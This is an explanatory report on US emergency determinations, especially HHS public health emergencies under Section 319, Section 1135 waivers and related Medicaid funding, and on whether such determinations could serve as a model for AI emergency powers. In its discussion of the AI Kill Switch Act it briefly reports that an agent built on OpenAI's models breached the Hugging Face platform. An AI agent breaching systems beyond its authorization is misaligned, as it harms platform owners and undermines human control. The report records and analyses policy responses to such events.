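# US public health emergency determinations as a model for AI emergencies

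## What is an emergency determination, and why consider one for AI?

An emergency determination is an official's formal conclusion that a condition described in a statute exists. US federal law uses these determinations for epidemics, hurricanes, military crises and foreign threats. Congress defines a set of powers in advance, specifies the condition for using them, and names the official who decides whether that condition exists. The government can use the powers only after the official makes the determination, but it can then use them immediately, without another vote in Congress.

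Presidents depend on this arrangement because they have no general emergency power of their own. *Emergency Authorities Under the National Emergencies Act* (Elsea, Sykes and colleagues, 2020), by attorneys at the Congressional Research Service, traces this to a 1952 Supreme Court ruling: a President's authority must come from either an act of Congress or the Constitution, and the Constitution's article on the presidency grants no general emergency power. An administration facing a crisis therefore has to find a statute.

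Emergency determinations are appealing because they let Congress debate how much power the government should have before a crisis, when there is no rush, and leave only a question of fact to decide during it. But the official who decides that question is usually the one who gains the powers. These statutes often require notice to Congress and set fixed expiry dates, which help limit this problem but do not remove it.

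The terms determination, declaration, power and order are easy to confuse, but the early weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic show how they differ. On 13 March 2020 President Trump concluded that the outbreak amounted to a national emergency, which was the determination. His Proclamation 9994 was the declaration, which gave that conclusion legal effect. A provision of military law that long predated the pandemic gives the government the power to call reservists to active duty during a national emergency. On 27 March Trump signed an executive order invoking that provision, which allowed the armed forces to order particular reservists to report. An order to report was the first of these steps that would legally require a particular person to do anything.

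A declaration generally makes powers available without obliging anyone to use them. An official may use all of them, or declare an emergency and issue no orders.

Statutes use "determination" and "declaration" inconsistently. Elsea and colleagues point out that Section 319 of the Public Health Service Act, the main health emergency provision, uses "determine" and "declare" with no apparent difference in meaning. In the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act (PREP Act), which protects the makers of certain medical products from lawsuits, they are separate steps. The Secretary of Health and Human Services (the HHS Secretary) first determines whether a threat is serious enough, and may then publish a declaration that puts the protection into effect. Without the declaration, the companies have no protection, even if the Secretary has determined that the threat is serious enough.

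### The three general tracks

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs emergencies that the President declares. Congress passed it to limit presidential emergency powers, but it does not define "national emergency", so the President has wide discretion to decide whether one exists. The Act does require him to name the statutory powers he intends to use, publish the proclamation in the Federal Register (the government's official journal), send it to Congress, and account for the spending every six months. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. Congress can end it sooner by joint resolution, but the President can veto the resolution, so ending an emergency against his wishes would probably take a two-thirds vote in each house.

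In July 2020 Elsea and colleagues counted 117 sections of the US Code that a national emergency could activate, and 36 national emergencies then in force. Presidents had renewed some of these emergencies for decades, which is a poor record for a law meant to end permanent emergencies. Presidents still use the law. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a new national emergency on 26 August 2026 to protect the bulk-power system, the high-voltage part of the electricity grid. According to Raw Story's *Trump declares national emergency over 'extraordinary' threat in America's power grid* (2026), the worry was that foreign-made equipment left the grid open to sabotage.

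The Stafford Act (the Robert T. Stafford Disaster Relief and Emergency Assistance Act) covers the help that the federal government gives to states and tribes. Usually a governor first asks for a declaration, on the ground that the state and its localities cannot handle the situation, and the President then decides. The President may declare an "emergency" without a request when the main responsibility is federal, as Trump did for COVID-19, but a "major disaster" declaration requires one. Declarations mostly provide relief, such as disaster loans, mortgage insurance, hospital care and road repairs. The Act's definition of a major disaster lists natural catastrophes and any fire, flood or explosion, whatever its cause. Pandemics are not on the list, but a statutory list may constrain officials less than its wording suggests. Trump declared major disasters for COVID-19 in a number of states,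 apparently the first time a President had done so for a public health incident.

Section 319 allows the HHS Secretary to make a public health emergency determination without the President. Under the U.S. Code's *Public health emergencies*, the Secretary may determine, after consulting "such public health officials as may be necessary", that a disease or disorder presents a public health emergency or that one otherwise exists, for example because of a bioterrorist attack. The Secretary must notify Congress within 48 hours, and the determination lasts up to 90 days and can be renewed. It makes far fewer powers available than a presidential emergency does, since Elsea and colleagues found 16 sections of the Code that expressly depend on it.

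Some powers require declarations on both tracks. HHS Secretary Alex Azar declared a public health emergency for COVID-19 on 31 January 2020, six weeks before Trump declared a national emergency. During those six weeks Azar could not waive Medicare's ordinary rules for hospitals, because Section 1135 of the Social Security Act allows such waivers only when there is both a Section 319 determination and a presidential declaration. Congress can thus reserve a stronger power for cases in which two officials agree.

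### The health agencies and their four findings

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is the federal health department, and three of its parts matter for emergencies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs, vaccines and medical devices companies may sell. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks outbreaks and helps to fight them. Congress, in the U.S. Code's *Facilities and capacities of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention*, says the CDC has an "essential role" against public health threats at home and abroad. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) is the department's preparedness office. Much of the scientific knowledge is in the agencies, but the HHS Secretary, whom the President appoints, makes the legal decision under Section 319.

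ASPR's *A Public Health Emergency Declaration* lists what the Secretary may do after a Section 319 finding, such as making grants and hiring temporary staff without the usual competition. Its companion page, *Public Health Emergency Declaration Q&As*, says a declaration may be a "necessary step" towards other, discretionary actions. Some of the best-known health emergency measures depend on different findings. The table sets out the four findings most relevant to a comparison with AI.

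| Finding | Who decides | Threshold | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health emergency (Section 319) | HHS Secretary | A disease or disorder presents a public health emergency, or one otherwise exists | Grants, contracts, staffing and some waivers become available |
| PREP Act declaration | HHS Secretary | A health threat is an emergency, or there is a credible risk that it will become one | Protection from most lawsuits for those who make, supply or give named products |
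| Emergency use authorization (EUA) | HHS Secretary makes the finding; FDA authorizes each product | An emergency, or significant potential for one, that involves a dangerous agent and affects national security or the health of Americans abroad | Doctors may use an unapproved product, or an approved one in a new way |
| Material threat determination (MTD) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent threatens the population enough to affect national security | The government may buy drugs and vaccines against the agent before any attack |

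The EUA row gives the public health route only. A material threat can serve as another ground for the same kind of authorization.

The thresholds differ widely in how early they can be met. Section 319 in its basic form requires an existing emergency. The PREP Act requires only a credible risk of a future one, and a material threat determination can be made before anyone is sick. The findings are also legally separate. Elsea and colleagues left the PREP Act and EUA powers off their list of 16 because neither depends on a Section 319 determination, even though both statutes use the term "public health emergency". A Secretary who wants liability protection for a vaccine maker must therefore make the PREP Act finding, whatever else the department has declared.

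The consequences are mostly to release money, lift rules or protect companies. A few impose duties. During a declared public health emergency, for example, the Secretary may require registered drug manufacturers to report how much they have made. But none of the four has the main effect of ordering a company to stop doing something, which is what most people have in mind when they call for emergency powers over AI.

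### Why the question has come up for AI

On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called AI a national emergency in a speech on the Senate floor. He urged Congress to pause work on advanced AI and to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. His reasons ranged from jobs, privacy and children's well-being to human extinction (Hindustan Times, *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*). He also pointed to recent disruptions in air travel, banking and email, and to a multi-day outage of a classified system at the National Security Agency. He granted that AI might turn out well without safeguards from Congress, but said he "would rather be safe than sorry" (The New Republic, *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*).

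The speech had no legal effect, because only the President can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act (Gioino 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). The Senate held no vote afterwards. Sanders's bill had not advanced since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Sanders plans to reintroduce it next year (Curi 2026, *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*).

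Sanders called AI a national emergency, but his declaration had little of the content of a legal emergency determination. A determination needs a stated condition, and he offered several of very different kinds. An official could investigate a run of outages and say within days or weeks whether AI had caused them, but a forecast that AI may escape human control is much harder to turn into a finding of fact. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reported that he drew a comparison with a health department that shuts a restaurant for making its customers sick. Health departments normally do that under standing inspection powers, without a declared emergency, so the comparison is quite a good argument for ordinary regulation but not for an emergency determination.

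If the President had made the declaration instead, he would have gained only the powers that Congress has already written. The obvious candidate, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, is a poor fit for AI. It gives him extensive control over foreign property and over transactions with foreign countries and entities, but it requires a threat whose source lies "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". A danger from a Chinese model might qualify, but it would be hard to apply the Act to a model that an American company trained in the United States.

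Trump maintains that he already has enough authority to rein in AI threats. In September 2026 he named the Defense Production Act and existing national security laws as tools for doing so, according to Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government steer private industry towards defense needs, and its main powers require no emergency finding. Trump invoked it in March 2020 for medical supplies. Phillips reports that experts warned that nobody has tested such laws against frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. Their doubt seems reasonable, because the Act was used in 2020 to increase production, and a dangerous model would call for the reverse.

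As far as reporting up to 3 December 2026 shows, Congress has passed no law that lets an official make an emergency finding about an AI system. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The accord that AI executives signed with Trump that month is voluntary, as is the testing scheme in his executive order of 2 June 2026. The order expressly rules out reading the scheme as mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The newest federal law related to AI, which Trump signed on 3 December, deals with construction permits and who pays for the electricity that data centers use, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*.

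Several bills would create something closer to an emergency power. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of certain AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Four months later it was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). This history is an argument for writing powers in advance. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on the oversight of frontier models, was still under revision on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

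Prospects for federal AI legislation improve in January, though not by as much as the election results might suggest. On the day of Sanders's speech, Arnold and Amdur called for Congress, rather than the states, to take decisive action (*Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan bills but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Any bill will also have to survive a presidential veto, as Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute notes (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026). With every member voting, an override takes 290 votes in the House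 and 67 in the Senate, so a law that Trump opposed would need roughly 30 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

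## How does the Health Secretary declare a public health emergency?

The HHS Secretary declares a public health emergency by signing a short determination under Section 319 of the Public Health Service Act. A single subsection of about 200 words sets out what the Secretary must find, whom he must consult, how long the finding lasts and when he must tell Congress. Congress let the Secretary decide what counts as an emergency.

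### What the Secretary has to do

The Secretary must find either that a disease or disorder presents a public health emergency or that a public health emergency otherwise exists. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* gives significant outbreaks of infectious disease and bioterrorist attacks as examples of the second kind, but it introduces them with the word "including", so the Secretary may go beyond them. A flu pandemic would fit either finding, while a hurricane would fit only the second because it is not a disease. Both findings give the Secretary the same powers under this section of the law.

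Section 319 requires the Health Secretary to consult the necessary public health officials, but it does not name them or require them to agree with him. He seems to decide for himself which officials are necessary, and on a literal reading he could decide that none are. Elsea and colleagues cite a stricter provision on emergency research, under which the Secretary has to consult the head of the National Institutes of Health, the FDA or the CDC before he finds that a disease is a public health emergency.

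Governors have no formal role in the decision, unlike in most Stafford Act declarations. A state's own declaration or request for federal help may be relevant to the Secretary's decision, but neither is required, according to *Public Health Service Act, Section 319* (2012), a fact sheet from the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials. ASPR advises state officials who want a declaration to contact HHS's regional emergency staff.

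A determination lasts 90 days unless the Secretary ends it sooner by declaring that the emergency is over. The Secretary can renew it any number of times "on the basis of the same or additional facts". He must therefore reconsider the emergency every three months to keep the determination in force, but he never has to show that anything has changed.

The Secretary must notify Congress within 48 hours after declaring an emergency and after each renewal. The Secretary does not need Congress's approval, and the notice need not contain any evidence. HHS must also keep the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Justice and the FBI informed, according to ASPR.

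### What Congress left out

Section 319 does not define a public health emergency. It sets no minimum number of cases or deaths and no test of severity. It also sets no standard of proof, so it is unclear how sure the Secretary must be. The Secretary does not have to publish the evidence and can renew a declaration without limit.

The Secretary does not have to give public reasons for declaring a public health emergency, though Congress set tighter rules for other emergency measures in the same section. During an emergency, the Secretary can suspend the Paperwork Reduction Act so that HHS can collect information from volunteers without review by White House budget officials. Secretaries who do this must post a brief justification online and state how long they expect the waiver to last. A governor who asks to move federally funded health workers to emergency duties must give an assurance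 that the existing workforce cannot cope, and each move can last only 30 days unless the Secretary extends it.

The main finding requires that an emergency "exists". Other parts of the section have lower thresholds. The paperwork waiver is available when a disease is "significantly likely" to become an emergency, and the section's emergency fund when there is "significant potential" for one. This contrast suggests that the risk of an emergency is not enough for the main finding.

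HHS loosely interprets the requirement that an emergency exist. ASPR, its preparedness agency, accepts that Section 319 does not mention potential emergencies, but maintains that the Secretary may act on conditions that exist before an outbreak or natural disaster, for example when a hurricane is approaching. HHS has gone further in practice. ASPR's list of past determinations includes one for the 2009 presidential inauguration, dated 16 January, four days before the event. An inauguration is neither a disease nor a disaster, so presumably officials were worried about what might happen in the crowd. If a Secretary can find that an emergency exists on those facts, the requirement does little to limit when he can declare one.

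### How the text developed

Congress first gave the Secretary this power in 1983. In November 2000 it repealed that version and replaced it with one containing the two findings still in the law. Under the new version, a determination lasted until the Secretary ended it.

Congress added the 90-day limit, the rule on renewals and the 48-hour notice in June 2002, in a bioterrorism law that followed the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters. For any emergency already in force, the 90 days started on the date of the new law. According to the 2022 *Primer* from the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, some reports indicate that HHS had already declared a national public health emergency after September 11. The evidence is thin, and ASPR's list doesn't include it. If the reports are right, that emergency had no set end for its first nine months.

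The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 put HHS in charge of the federal medical response to emergencies. It also set up the office that became ASPR. It reorganized the people around Section 319 but apparently left the section itself alone, since the U.S. Code's record of amendments has no entry for 2006. Later laws did amend the section:

- In 2013 Congress added the temporary reassignment of state and local health workers.
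- In 2016 it added the paperwork waiver.
- In 2019 it let the Secretary use the emergency fund before an emergency begins.
- In 2022 it added a faster way to hire staff, and reports to Congress on the national stockpile of medical supplies.

None of these laws changed the two findings, which were still in the U.S. Code as of mid-2026. For more than twenty years, Congress has added powers and reporting duties to the section without revisiting what counts as an emergency.

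The Health Secretary's power to declare an emergency does not depend on renewal of the 2006 Act, because the subsection that contains the two findings has no end date. The Act itself needs periodic renewal, and Congress has fallen behind. Many provisions from the 2019 renewal had expired by September 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2024). Most of these authorized spending, and Congress kept funding several of the programs anyway. It extended seven provisions with fixed end dates to 31 December 2024, and in June 2024 it was still debating a multiyear renewal. The Act's status in late 2026 is unclear.

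### A determination, line by line

The HHS Secretary typically declares a public health emergency in one sentence of about 80 words. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. did so for Hawaii on 21 April 2026, four weeks after the end of the storms, floods and landslides that struck the state between 10 and 24 March (Kennedy, 2026).

Kennedy gave only one reason, at the start of the sentence: "As a result of the consequences of severe storms, flooding, landslides, and mudslides". This identifies the event but not the health problem. He did not mention injuries, contaminated water or damaged hospitals, and he gave no figures.

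Kennedy next stated that he had consulted "with public health officials as necessary", a phrase that closely follows the statute. He did not name the officials or describe their advice. He then cited Section 319 as his authority without specifying which of its two possible findings he was making.

The sentence ends with the determination that a public health emergency "exists and has existed since March 10, 2026". Kennedy had backdated the emergency by six weeks, to the first day of the storms. Section 319 has no provision for backdating, but Secretary Azar did the same in 2020, when he dated the COVID-19 emergency to 27 January, four days before he signed the determination. The start date can have practical effects because waivers of Medicare rules may apply retroactively from the beginning of the emergency period.

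HHS also counts the 90 days from the backdated effective date, which is stricter than the law requires. Under Section 319 the period begins on the day the Secretary makes the determination, so Kennedy's finding of 21 April could have lasted until 20 July. HHS instead counted from 10 March, and Kennedy renewed the finding with effect from 8 June, 90 days later. The first determination therefore lasted only 48 days after he signed it. Kennedy (2026) renewed it again on 4 September, with effect from 6 September, after another 90 days.

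The September renewal gives just as little explanation. It cites the "continued consequences" of storms that had ended more than five months earlier, but does not specify those consequences.

Kennedy may still have had evidence. Nobody doubts that the storms happened, and HHS sometimes explains its reasons outside the determination. When the acting Secretary declared the opioid crisis an emergency in 2017, officials pointed to rising overdose deaths and emergency department visits, according to the American Action Forum. But the Hawaii determination itself gives readers no evidence they could use to check whether the state still had a public health emergency in September 2026.

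### What Secretaries have declared

ASPR's list goes back to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. On 17 August 2026 it had 169 entries, of which 89 were first determinations and 80 were renewals.

| Type of emergency | First determinations | Renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Storms and floods | 75 | 18 |
| Wildfires | 7 | 6 |
| Infectious disease | 4 | 21 |
| Other | 3 | 35 |
| Total | 89 | 80 |

The four infectious diseases are H1N1 flu, Zika, COVID-19 and mpox. The "other" row covers the opioid crisis, earthquakes in Puerto Rico and the 2009 inauguration. All 35 renewals in that row are for the opioid crisis.

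These figures count documents rather than disasters, because HHS often issues a separate determination for each state. Katrina accounts for 12 entries, including Utah and Colorado, which were far from the storm but presumably took in people who had fled it. The list also has gaps. For example, it has no Katrina entry for Louisiana, and it includes a renewal for Typhoon Yutu but not the original determination. The list has grown since August, as HHS (2026) announced two more determinations on 14 October, for Florida and Alabama after Hurricane Isaias.

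Even allowing for these flaws, more than nine in ten first determinations have been for storms, floods or wildfires. None has been for a bioterrorist attack, although Congress gave outbreaks and bioterrorism as its examples. The Secretary is therefore usually responding to an obvious event, and the lack of a definition hardly matters. It matters more for diseases and addiction. These account for only five of the first determinations but 56 of the 80 renewals, because it is much harder to say when such an emergency begins or ends.

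The Secretary also has discretion not to declare an emergency. The United States had 2,289 confirmed measles cases in 2025 and 5,412 reported cases in 2026 by mid-November, the most since 1991, according to Mother Jones' *America’s measles elimination status has been revoked* (2026). ASPR's list had no measles entry on 17 August, well over a year after the outbreaks began. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, declared a state emergency in early October, when the state had identified at least 108 cases, according to Common Dreams' *NY Declares Measles 'Emergency' as Neighboring PA Surpasses 1,000 Cases*. Her order let more health workers give the vaccine and required them to report vaccinations within 72 hours.

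Mother Jones blames the outbreaks on Kennedy's attacks on vaccination, which makes the lack of a federal finding look suspicious. But HHS may not have needed one, because it can help states fight an outbreak under its ordinary powers. The CDC's director, Erica Schwartz, said that the government had invested $100 million in state and local health departments to reach the affected communities. Section 319 does not require a Secretary to consider whether a large outbreak is an emergency, or to explain why he thinks it is not, so outsiders can only guess at the reason.

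### Should Congress define a public health emergency?

The best argument for leaving "public health emergency" undefined is that nobody can list future emergencies in advance. HHS relies on the lack of a definition when it claims the right to act before a storm arrives. A narrower law can leave officials unsure whether they have the power to respond to a new threat, so they may hesitate, or act and risk a lawsuit. For example, President Clinton used the Stafford Act to release federal money after West Nile virus outbreaks in New York and New Jersey in 2000, but the American Action Forum points out that it is unclear whether the Act covers infectious disease.

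Open wording also lets a Secretary act quickly, by signing one sentence on the day he decides that help is needed. If the law required a minimum number of cases, he would have to rely on early counts, which are often too low because few people have been tested.

The argument for a threshold is that it would make emergency declarations more predictable and restrain the Secretary. The American Action Forum notes that no law or rule sets a required level of urgency or severity, which leaves the Secretary with broad authority. It worries mainly about emergencies that last for years, because temporary changes become harder to undo the longer they stay in place. Hospitals and states also need to plan for the end of an emergency, but the Secretary can end one without warning. In January 2021 HHS made a useful promise to give 60 days' notice before ending the COVID-19 emergency, though Section 319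 didn't require it.

The think tank did not propose a threshold, but it broadly described a public health emergency as a health threat from an outbreak, a natural disaster or bioterrorism that carries a high probability of death or long-term disorder and calls for more than ordinary measures. This description would probably rule out the 2009 inauguration. It is less clear whether a typical hurricane would qualify, because the probability of death is high for a few people and very low for most of the state. Officials would still have to use their judgment to apply the description.

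A severity threshold would also do little about long emergencies. COVID-19 and opioids kept killing large numbers of people for years, so both would probably have met the threshold at many of their renewals. Limiting the number of renewals, or requiring new evidence for each one, would address that problem more directly. A threshold also wouldn't help with measles unless it required the Secretary to act once cases reached a certain level, and few Secretaries would want that requirement.

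Open wording seems right for Section 319 as it stands, because a declaration mostly releases help and relaxes rules, and an unnecessary one does limited harm. The argument would be much weaker if the same finding let the Secretary shut down a business. The lack of published reasons is harder to defend, since Congress could fix it without giving up speed or flexibility. It could require the Secretary to post a brief justification online for every determination and renewal, as the law already does for paperwork waivers.

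## What legal powers does a declaration switch on?

A Section 319 declaration makes available powers that Congress has written into many laws. Some are in Section 319 itself. Others are in statutes on drugs, employee benefits, Medicare and the armed forces, which have clauses that apply during a public health emergency.

### The powers on the list

The table takes the 16 sections of the U.S. Code on the list by Elsea and colleagues and sorts them by their main effect. It leaves out the powers in Section 319 itself.

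| Main effect | Sections | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Relax rules | 9 | Medicare and Medicaid requirements (Section 1135), HIV programs, mental health grants, poison control centers, infectious disease reporting, drug tracing, deadlines for employee benefit plans, telemedicine prescriptions of controlled drugs, and where military veterinarians may work |
| Speed grants and contracts | 3 | A reserve fund for infectious diseases, supplies in place of grant money, and contractors who work out what to pay health workers |
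| Move staff | 1 | Deployment of the Public Health Service's uniformed officers |
| Change payment | 1 | The price Medicare pays for certain drugs |
| Impose duties | 2 | Reports from drug manufacturers on their output and from device manufacturers on likely shortages |

The sorting is rough, because a Section 1135 waiver also affects what Medicare pays. The count is also rough. The attorneys left out laws that Congress wrote only for COVID-19 and warned that their search might have missed some powers. They also counted the provision on military veterinarians, although they cite it elsewhere in the same report as an example of the laws they excluded.

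Most of these provisions are narrow. The payment power, for instance, addresses a lag in Medicare's drug payments. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled people, normally pays for many of the drugs that doctors give in their clinics based on the manufacturer's average sales price from two quarters earlier. If a shortage makes the price jump, a clinic may pay more for the drug than Medicare reimburses. During a declared emergency, the Secretary may use the wholesale price or another reasonable measure until the average catches up. According to ASPR, he can do this only if difficulty in obtaining the drug is documented.

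A declaration adds less than the list of 16 sections suggests, because a few of them do not strictly need one. The Secretary can deploy the uniformed officers in any emergency he judges appropriate, and he can open the reserve fund for a serious infectious disease emergency that has significant potential to happen soon. ASPR's *Legal Authority of the Secretary* also notes that HHS may be able to make grants and hire temporary staff under its ordinary authority.

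ASPR also lists several powers that are missing from the attorneys' list of 16. State and local governments can spend federal grants through supply contracts the federal government has already negotiated for itself. The Secretary of Defense can send military trauma teams that work in civilian hospitals. The Department of Labor can pay for disaster relief jobs. For the first 90 days, volunteer health professionals on certain official registers face liability only under the laws of the state where they are working.

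The list also changes over time. Section 319 itself lets a governor move federally funded health workers to emergency duties, but only until a set date, which Congress has extended eight times since September 2023, according to the U.S. Code. One of those extensions, in November 2025, came six weeks after the power had expired. The power is due to lapse again on 31 December 2026, so a declaration in January 2027 could release fewer powers than one made a month earlier.

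A declaration automatically relaxes at least one rule. Drug companies and wholesalers must normally trace medicines through the supply chain, but ASPR explains that the tracing rules stop applying to emergency supplies as soon as the Secretary makes one. Most of the other powers are discretionary, and the most important, the Section 1135 waiver, also depends on the President.

### How a Section 1135 waiver works

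Hospitals have to follow detailed federal rules to receive money from Medicare and from Medicaid, the joint federal and state insurance program for people on low incomes. In a disaster these rules can get in the way of treating patients. Section 1135 of the Social Security Act lets the HHS Secretary suspend some of them, through a procedure that the U.S. Code's *Authority to waive requirements during national emergencies* sets out in detail:

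1. The President declares an emergency or disaster under the National Emergencies Act or the Stafford Act.
2. The HHS Secretary declares a public health emergency under Section 319. The declarations can come in either order, but waivers can apply only in places and at times that both of them cover.
3. The Secretary notifies Congress at least two days before he uses the power. He must specify the rules he will waive, the providers and area affected, and how long the waiver will last. He must also certify that it is necessary.
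4. The Secretary issues the waiver, which he may backdate to the start of the period that both declarations cover.
5. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the part of HHS that runs the two programs, applies the waiver to hospitals and other providers.
6. The waiver ends after 60 days unless the Secretary extends it. It ends sooner if either declaration does.

The Secretary must also report to Congress within a year after the emergency ends, with an evaluation of what he did and any recommendations for future emergencies.

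CMS can apply a waiver in two ways. According to MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, CMS uses a blanket waiver when all the similar providers in an area need the same change. The waiver then covers all of them, and CMS's *Coronavirus waivers & flexibilities* states that they do not have to apply for it. Otherwise, a hospital asks CMS to waive a particular rule, and CMS decides case by case.

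CMS announced blanket waivers on 13 March 2020, the day President Trump declared the national emergency, according to a law firm's note on JD Supra. The waiver formally took effect at 6 p.m. on 15 March, according to Hooper Lundy, another law firm, which fits the two days' notice that Congress requires. It applied retroactively to 1 March, the start date that Trump's proclamation gave for the national emergency. A hospital that had broken one of the waived rules in early March could therefore still be paid.

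The table gives some examples of what a hospital may do under a waiver.

| Ordinary rule | What a waiver allows | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency department must examine anyone who arrives, and generally must stabilize patients before transferring them | The hospital may send people elsewhere for examination under a state emergency plan, or transfer an unstable patient if the emergency makes it necessary | 72 hours, or longer in a pandemic |
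| Medicare and Medicaid require doctors to have a license in the state where they work | The programs may pay for care by a doctor with an equivalent license from another state | The state must still allow the doctor to practice |
| Psychiatric and rehabilitation units are separate from the wards for acute patients | The hospital may put acute patients in those units | The life of the waiver |
| The hospital must get a patient's agreement before it speaks to family or friends | The hospital faces no penalty if it does not | 72 hours |

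The license waiver in the table applies only to payment under the federal programs, as ASPR's *Section 1135 Waivers* explains. A Texas doctor who flies to Florida after a hurricane still needs Florida's permission to treat anyone there.

Under a Section 1135 waiver, a hospital that acts in good faith but cannot comply with a rule may still receive payment and avoid sanctions, unless it has committed fraud or abuse. Hospitals can choose whether to use a waiver.

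When a hospital gains flexibility, however, a patient may be sent away from the nearest emergency department or find that a nurse has discussed his condition with a relative. Congress seems to have recognized these risks, because it put the strictest limits on the waivers for emergency care and privacy. These waivers normally last only 72 hours after a hospital puts its disaster plan into effect, and the hospital may not discriminate between patients based on how they pay or whether they can.

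### Do two keys make a difference?

Section 1135 waivers require two declarations, one from the President and one from the HHS Secretary. The President appoints the Secretary and can dismiss him, so a President who wanted waivers could probably get both. The rule is better at preventing a Secretary from acting alone. After Azar made his declaration, he had to wait six weeks for Trump to declare a national emergency before he could grant waivers.

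Requiring both declarations is a stronger check for storms, because the President then usually makes a Stafford Act declaration, which normally starts with a governor's request. Someone outside the federal government has therefore also concluded that the state needs help. Waivers can apply only where the two declarations overlap. If the President declares a disaster in one state and the Secretary declares a health emergency in that state and two others, the waivers can apply only in the first.

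In 2020, Congress found it too slow to require declarations from both the President and the Secretary. On 6 March, a week before Trump's declaration, it let the Secretary waive Medicare's limits on telehealth (medical appointments by phone or video) based only on his own COVID-19 declaration. In March 2021 it did the same for certain ambulance calls. Medicare normally pays for an ambulance only if it takes the patient somewhere, but during the pandemic some local emergency services had told crews not to transport every patient. Both exceptions apply only to the COVID-19 declaration of 31 January 2020, so a Secretary would still need the President's declaration to issue these waivers in another pandemic.

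### The Medicaid money that Congress tied to the emergency

Congress can also attach new consequences to a declaration after the Secretary has made it. The largest example from the pandemic concerned Medicaid. The federal government ordinarily pays 50 to 77 percent of the cost for most groups of enrollees, depending on a state's income per person, and its average share of all Medicaid spending is 65 percent (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, *Families First Coronavirus Response Act*, 2020).

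The Families First Act, which Trump signed on 18 March 2020, raised the federal share by 6.2 percentage points. In Arkansas it rose from 71.4 to 77.6 percent, according to ACHI, a health policy center in the state. That cut the state's own share by more than a fifth, from 28.6 to 22.4 percent.

In return, states had to keep people enrolled unless they asked to leave or moved out of the state, and could not make it harder to qualify. CMS later softened these conditions. Dolan, Musumeci and colleagues (2020) reported in *Medicaid Maintenance of Eligibility (MOE) Requirements* that the new interpretation let states reduce benefits, charge patients more and end coverage in some cases.

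The extra money lasted until the end of the calendar quarter in which the public health emergency ended, as the Congressional Research Service (2020) explained. If the Secretary ended the emergency on 1 April instead of 31 March, states would therefore receive the money for another three months, until 30 June. The Foundation for Government Accountability, a conservative campaign group, put the expected benefit to states at $9–10 billion a quarter in *Congress’s Medicaid funding increase creates massive legal uncertainty for states*, and on that estimate the one-day delay would be worth at least $9 billion to them.

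There was a reasonable case for tying the aid to the declaration. In March 2020 nobody knew how long the pandemic would last, and the link meant that states would not lose the aid halfway through. The Secretary's legal task every 90 days was to decide whether a public health emergency still existed, but because of the link, his decision also determined whether states would keep billions of dollars and whether they could start removing people from Medicaid. Ending the emergency would affect more people the longer it lasted.

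Congress ended the link between the extra money and the emergency in a spending law that President Biden signed on 29 December 2022. The money would instead shrink on fixed dates. According to CMS, the increase was 6.2 percentage points in the first quarter of 2023, 5 in the second, 2.5 in the third and 1.5 in the fourth, with nothing from January 2024. States could start removing people from Medicaid in April 2023.

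A month later the administration announced that it would end both COVID-19 emergencies on 11 May 2023. The timing is only weak evidence that the public health emergency had continued because of the Medicaid money, since the administration had another reason to set a date. The House was about to vote on two measures to end the emergencies immediately, and it passed them on 31 January and 1 February, according to the AAMC, which represents medical schools and teaching hospitals.

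In its *Statement of Administration Policy* (2023), the White House Office of Management and Budget opposed the House measures because so much had come to depend on the declaration. It warned that an abrupt end would cause "wide-ranging chaos and uncertainty" in health care. Hospitals and nursing homes would lose waivers before they had retrained staff and changed their billing, and millions of patients could lose access to telehealth. The office gave no figures for infections or deaths and did not argue that the virus still called for an emergency.

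The office also claimed that tens of millions of people might abruptly lose health insurance and that states might lose billions of dollars. This is hard to reconcile with the December law, under which the funding no longer depended on the emergency. The office's point about hospitals was stronger, because their waivers still depended on the declarations.

### What happened to Medicaid enrollment

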